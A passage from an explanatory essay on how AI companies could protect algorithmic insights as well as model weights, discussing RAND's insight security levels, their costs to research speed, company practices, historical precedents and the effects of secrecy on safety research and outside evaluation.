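His predictions about China look less accurate. He predicted that the country would begin merging its AI companies into a national project around the middle of 2026, and that its weight security would reach the third level by the end of the year. But in late 2026 Chinese companies were still competing, and Moonshot had released the weights of its best models for anyone to download.

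Dean's levels also leave out distillation, although the NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, before he published the levels.

Newer forecasts also focus on weights. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading laboratory by 2027. Of the report's 69 past predictions since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 didn't, which is some reason for caution. But those predictions were of very different kinds, so their record is a poor guide to the odds of this one.

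A theft of weights could become obvious if someone released the stolen model, but forecasting the theft of secrets requires evidence from inside the companies. The number of people with access to the most valuable insights would be good evidence to collect first, because a company could give it to an auditor without revealing the insights.

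## What protecting algorithmic insights would require and cost

To protect an algorithmic insight, a company mostly has to limit who knows it and where it is written down. RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, describe how strict those limits would need to be to resist each class of attacker. From ISL2 up, the levels rely mainly on compartmentalization, which reduces both how much one spy or stolen password can reveal and how many people know enough to reproduce the company's best work.

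### Which weight controls carry over

Each insight level includes all the measures in the weight level of the same number. Some of those measures protect a training recipe about as well as they protect a weights file, while others barely help protect the recipe.

| Control | Effect on a weights file | Effect on a training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and access lists | Keep out outsiders and most staff | Much the same, for written copies |
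| Prompt software updates | Close known ways in | Much the same, but they have to reach every researcher's computer |
| Staff vetting | Reduces the number of likely thieves | More important, because staff can memorise the recipe |
| Keeping the asset only on servers | Removes laptops as a target | Rarely practical, because people read, edit and discuss it |
| Caps on outgoing data | Can make copying take years | Almost none |
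| Interfaces that hide the asset | Let people use a model without touching the file | Work only for colleagues who can use the recipe without reading it |

The last control may be useful for protecting recipes, because a training team could offer its recipe as an internal service, letting colleagues submit data and get back a trained model without seeing the settings. Under a similar control in ISL3, software assembles the sensitive parts only when a job runs and restricts access to them afterwards. But the people who improve the recipe still have to read it.

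Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider completely isolating insights extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. RAND's weights study could set out rules for five specific environments, such as training clusters and public services, because a weights file is stored in a known place. The follow-up study has no equivalent set of rules because the same insight can exist almost anywhere people work.

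### From ISL1 to ISL5

The levels are cumulative, so each of these descriptions covers only what is new:

- **ISL1** adds very little to WSL1. The company installs software that detects intruders on its networks and staff computers, keeps experimental models off the public internet, and has staff sign confidentiality agreements that mention insights. Any employee who can log in can still read any team's research.
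- **ISL2** introduces need-to-know sharing, which managers enforce informally. Staff can't send sensitive research by text message or personal email. The company encrypts and manages every device that holds it, and has a formal procedure for people who leave. It also restricts the use of sensitive documents to train models that outsiders can query, because those models might repeat them.
- **ISL3** turns informal sharing rules into formal compartments, each with a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. Software enforces the lists and watches for unusual transfers. The company bans personal devices and USB drives from AI research, screens new staff, looks for changes in how people use its systems, and carries out random spot checks. It also makes sure that nobody can read a screen or whiteboard through a window.
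- **ISL4** gives each compartment separate encryption keys. The operating system tracks copies of sensitive files and blocks them from leaving. Opening the most sensitive material takes two people. Offices have soundproof rooms, shielding against radio signals and no Wi-Fi. Staff need approval for some foreign travel, disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and take mandatory holidays so that a stand-in might notice anything irregular.
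- **ISL5** puts the most sensitive compartments in separate, isolated buildings. Each person works in only one of them, has a government clearance or equivalent vetting, and can't work remotely. Some staff might have to live on site. Compartments use different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't expose them all.

RAND's researchers think many AI developers may already have the measures in the first two levels. They compare ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors do. They describe ISL4 and ISL5 as "a fundamentally different mode of operation" that would probably need government help.

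The higher levels may also take years to reach, because a company has to build and accredit an isolated facility, vet hundreds of people and check its hardware suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise companies that might need ISL3 or above within several years to start preparing early, even if they haven't settled on a level.

### One recipe in three forms

RAND's example of a recipe pasted into a busy chat channel comes from an appendix that follows the same request through each security level. In the request, Dr. Chen on the data team needs to know how well the training team's recipe works with different mixes of data.

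At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, and Chen gets a summary that answers her question. An intruder who takes over her account gets the summary but not the recipe.

At ISL3, the two teams' compartments have codewords, and Chen never sees a document from the other team's compartment. Someone authorized to read the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, then sends it through a channel that logs the transfer. The monitoring software raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. An employee who tried to collect secrets from many teams would trigger many such alerts.

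At ISL4, two people on the training team have to approve the request. Chen's copy carries a hidden marker that identifies it as hers, and her computer applies the same restrictions to anything she writes based on it. An attacker who controlled every server in her compartment still couldn't decrypt the recipe.

The recipe exists as code, as a document and in its author's memory. The table lists some of the main measures that would protect each form.

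| Form | ISL2 | ISL3 | ISL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Access by role, encrypted disks | No USB drives, limits on copying and pasting, tagged files | Separate keys, tracking of copies, an isolated production network |
| Document | Sharing by need, secure disposal | Sensitivity labels, watermarks, clear desks | Marked copies that expire, searches when leaving |
| Author's memory | Security training, exit procedures | Background screening, an agreement for each compartment | Soundproof rooms, travel rules, disclosure of relationships |

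The measures for code and documents can physically stop someone from copying them. The measures for what an insight's author remembers make the author less likely to talk, or more likely to get caught. None of the measures added by the five insight levels would stop the author from joining a competitor, although the draft SL5 standard places some restrictions on what staff in the most sensitive roles do after leaving.

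A hidden marker can't trace a leak made in conversation either, but a "canary trap", another ISL4 measure, sometimes could. The company gives different people slightly different versions of a recipe, and if one of the altered settings turns up elsewhere, it knows whose version leaked. But someone might use an altered setting in a real training run, so the company would have to choose alterations that don't affect the result much.

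Compartments also make it harder to combine ideas. Ten compartments form 45 pairs, and someone has to prepare and check a summary for any exchange between two of them. If 200 researchers each made one request a week, and each request took two hours of other people's time, answering them would occupy ten full-time staff. Chen would also get an answer only to the question she asked, whereas reading the recipe might have shown her that it was the wrong question.

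### What "we meet SL4" would tell an outsider

In 2024, a company that said it met SL4 could only have been talking about model weights. RAND now uses "SL" for both its weight scale and its algorithmic insight scale, so the same claim might refer to weights, insights or both.

In RAND's example, a company protects its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2. The weights should then withstand most attackers with $10 million to spend, but the insights should withstand most attackers with only $10,000. A company might reasonably choose this if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights, but the claim "we meet SL4" would leave out the weaker protection for its insights.

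An outsider would learn more from a claim to meet ISL4, since ISL4 implies WSL4 as well. But the claim might apply to only one recipe, because a company could keep its newest method in an ISL4 compartment and leave years of other research open to all staff.

"Meet" is also ambiguous. A company that says it meets a level might mean that it has installed the listed measures or that it expects to stop the attackers the level is designed for. The lists are also inconsistent in places. RAND's overview puts authorization lists for compartments at ISL2, but its detailed appendix introduces them at ISL3 and describes ISL2 as informal.

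A company could make its statement more useful by giving separate levels for weights and insights, estimating what share of its research each level covers, and naming whoever checked. It could do all this without revealing the insights.

### What companies do in practice

OpenAI had some of the higher-level measures by July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had limited staff access to information about sensitive projects through a system of "tents". During the development of o1, for example, employees in shared offices had to check that a colleague was in the o1 tent before discussing the project. The company also kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection, used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms, and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

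The tents resemble ISL3 compartments, while the isolated computers and fingerprint scans resemble ISL4 measures. These alone don't put OpenAI at either level, because a few strong measures don't make up for missing ones. DeepSeek's quick follow-up to o1 doesn't show that the tents failed, since DeepSeek may have done the work independently.

A smaller company can be stricter. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with about 20 employees, asked job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container before an interview. Because the company had so few people and no product to support, strict rules would probably disrupt it much less than they would OpenAI.

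More recent announcements have included less about insights. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights", according to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The quoted passage doesn't mention training methods. Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

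Some of this work may also protect research, especially if Anthropic tightens security across its networks. But a company could do everything Amodei describes without changing its chat channels.

The delay shows that at least one leading company will give up time for security. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

### What slower research would cost

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would disrupt research, including soundproofing and shielding, which divided cybersecurity specialists from those with intelligence backgrounds. Both sides mostly agreed on the facts, accepting that strong security would be expensive and that attackers were a serious problem, but they disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the expense.

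Brundage argues that a company can't accept security that slows it down by, say, 50% or drives its researchers to a competitor. Dividing up information also leaves fewer people to look at each problem. He thinks requiring a security clearance for everyone in frontier research is unworkable because American companies depend on so many people who aren't citizens. ISL5 would have the same problem because, as RAND describes it, it restricts specific insights to staff within a single country's clearance system and doesn't allow routine sharing with foreign nationals. A company that applied these restrictions widely might lose more knowledge through resignations than it would have lost to spies.

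In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States is better off doing research at 90% speed and keeping its secrets than moving at full speed while rivals steal everything. He concedes that a 10% slowdown could hurt a company that adopted strict security alone, so he wants every American laboratory to adopt it. He also expects the government to impose strict security eventually and thinks a gradual start would do less damage than a sudden crackdown.

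Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much rivals rely on leaks. Suppose security slows the leader's research by a fraction s and, by stopping leaks, slows a rival's by a fraction d. The leader then progresses at a speed of 1 − s and the rival at 1 − d, so the lead grows only if

d > s

If the rival learns nothing from leaks (d is zero), a leader with a three-month advantage would lose it in two and a half years with a 10% slowdown, or in six months with a 50% slowdown. If leaks provide a fifth of the rival's progress, the 10% slowdown would be worth accepting, but the 50% slowdown still wouldn't be.

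Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes that d is close to one, which is hard to reconcile with the amount of original work Chinese companies have published. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies knows the real value of d. The slowdown is uncertain too. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the effect of secure government-style facilities on project speed among the questions that still need research. They also think security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights.

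Governments could pay for some of this protection. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists, who favoured public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially, as well as vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI. They ranked confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect information during processing, fourth in importance among the priorities. It could protect code and data as well as weights, but not what programmers remember. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells AI security services and could profit from the paper's recommendations.

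In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings that would let the United States protect AI against the strongest states if that became necessary. The country would have to build some of the facilities in advance, but researchers wouldn't have to work under the strictest rules until that protection was needed.

### Trading firms and the fission secret

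Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms as companies that keep short, valuable secrets, but they don't always succeed. In April 2024, Jane Street sued two former traders and the hedge fund they had joined, accusing them of taking a very valuable strategy. The defendants denied it, and the parties settled that December. Jane Street said it noticed its profits from the strategy falling after the traders left, a warning that an AI company doesn't get when a rival starts using its training recipe.

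Trading firms can also protect secrets by paying departing staff to stay out of the industry for a year or more. California's ban on most non-compete agreements prevents employers there from doing the same. Traders lose money if a strategy gets out, because other people's trades use up the profit. An AI researcher, by contrast, may gain from openness, since published work builds a reputation. The comparison supports keeping a few secrets among a few well-paid people, but it applies much less to a laboratory with thousands of staff.

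The other precedent is the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign to keep research on nuclear fission secret. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption incorrectly, and the German project pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner argues that publishing Fermi's result would have exposed the error, and that the choice of heavy water doomed the German effort.

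If so, withholding one measurement changed the course of a weapons programme. But some historians doubt it was so decisive. They say German officials learned that impurities had spoiled Germany's own measurement and still chose heavy water because they thought sufficiently pure graphite would be too expensive.

Secrecy about fission also failed in two ways. Szilard's first attempt to keep fission research unpublished failed in 1939 when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. Any agreement among American AI companies would have the same weakness, because a Chinese developer could publish the method they were protecting. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, took this as a sign of a bomb project, and wrote to Stalin about it. A company that suddenly stops publishing on one subject might give its rivals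 a similar hint.

### Safety research and outside scrutiny

Strict secrecy could stop companies from learning each other's safety methods. A company at ISL4 would review papers, blog posts and social media profiles before publication if they might touch on sensitive research. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that part of Anthropic's strategy for making the whole industry safer is to publish safety methods for other companies to adopt.

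A reviewer could approve safety papers and hold back the rest, but many methods improve both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models follow people's wishes more reliably and made them much more useful. Under strict rules, a company might well have kept it secret. Companies could still share evidence that a method works and offer the details privately to other developers, although each recipient would have to protect those details.

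Compartments can also hide problems from a company's own staff. A safety researcher who can't see how a model was trained may miss the reason for its bad behaviour, and at ISL5 might not know whom to ask. From ISL2 upward, RAND includes protected channels for reporting concerns, but staff can't use them to report problems they aren't allowed to see.

Strict compartments could also limit what outside evaluators see. Amodei wants companies to host evaluators with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. That access would be very broad in a company where any employee can read almost anything, but it might reveal rather little where compartments confine an ordinary employee to one part of the research. Evaluators would need permission to look across compartments, which ISL5 denies to staff in the most sensitive ones.

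Giving evaluators access to algorithmic secrets would add some risk, but perhaps not much. If each person has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, adding ten evaluators to the 100 people who know a secret raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 39% to 42%. A company could offset this by revoking access for ten employees who don't need it. Security is therefore a weak excuse for excluding a small team of well-vetted evaluators, though a better reason for not publishing everything they find.

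Governments may also want to see what their rivals are doing, and Barnett and Scher ask whether some security could be harmful because it reduces this visibility. They describe a possible world in which countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Security there would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for governments to observe one another, which is a precarious balance to rely on. Under an agreement, countries could instead disclose their computing power and test results without handing over training recipes.

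### Power and diffusion

If only a few dozen people understand how to build the most powerful AI, they may gain a lot of power over everyone else. Barnett and Scher warn that a government-led AI project could end in an authoritarian seizure of power, and that centralized control of computing carries a similar risk. ISL5 could make this more likely by bringing the government into a small, closed project whose staff know little about one another's work.

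Some security measures would help prevent abuse. Requiring two people to open a sensitive file, for example, also stops one executive from using it alone. But this doesn't help if both people are involved in the abuse, and strict secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to notice, so outside evaluators and reporting channels would be more important than they are in an open company. A company can also keep its algorithmic insights secret while selling wide access to the resulting models, which spreads some of the benefits but leaves the company in control of future models.

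Others think research should spread. Better algorithms let smaller companies and poorer countries do more with the chips they have, and the industry grew out of published work such as the transformer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that whether the spread of broad improvements is good for society is a complex and highly contested question. They point out that a technique for better medical reasoning is very different from one that makes weapons easier to build.

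Barnett and Scher see the same efficiency gains as a danger. As algorithms improve, more of the world's existing chips become powerful enough for dangerous AI, which makes any future limits harder to enforce. They therefore think governments may have to restrict publication of high-risk secrets as well as prevent their theft. This view is most convincing to people who believe, as they do, that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Someone more worried about a few companies dominating the industry could accept the same facts and want the opposite policy.

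Security may be unable to stop the spread of insights that rivals can soon work out for themselves, but even a delay could matter if companies or governments used the time to prepare for a dangerous capability.

RAND leaves companies to decide which insights deserve protection by weighing an insight's potential for harm, the chance that someone else will discover it, the state of competition and the pace of AI. People who disagree about secrecy can therefore use the same framework, but a regulator couldn't require "ISL4 for algorithmic insights" without first deciding which insights to cover.

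Choosing carefully which insights to protect would also save a lot of money. Suppose strict rules reduce a researcher's productivity by 5%, and each researcher costs $1 million a year. Applying the rules to 500 researchers would cost $25 million a year, while applying them to the 24 who know one important recipe would cost $1.2 million. The company could review the recipe every few months and lift the restrictions once a rival had published something similar.
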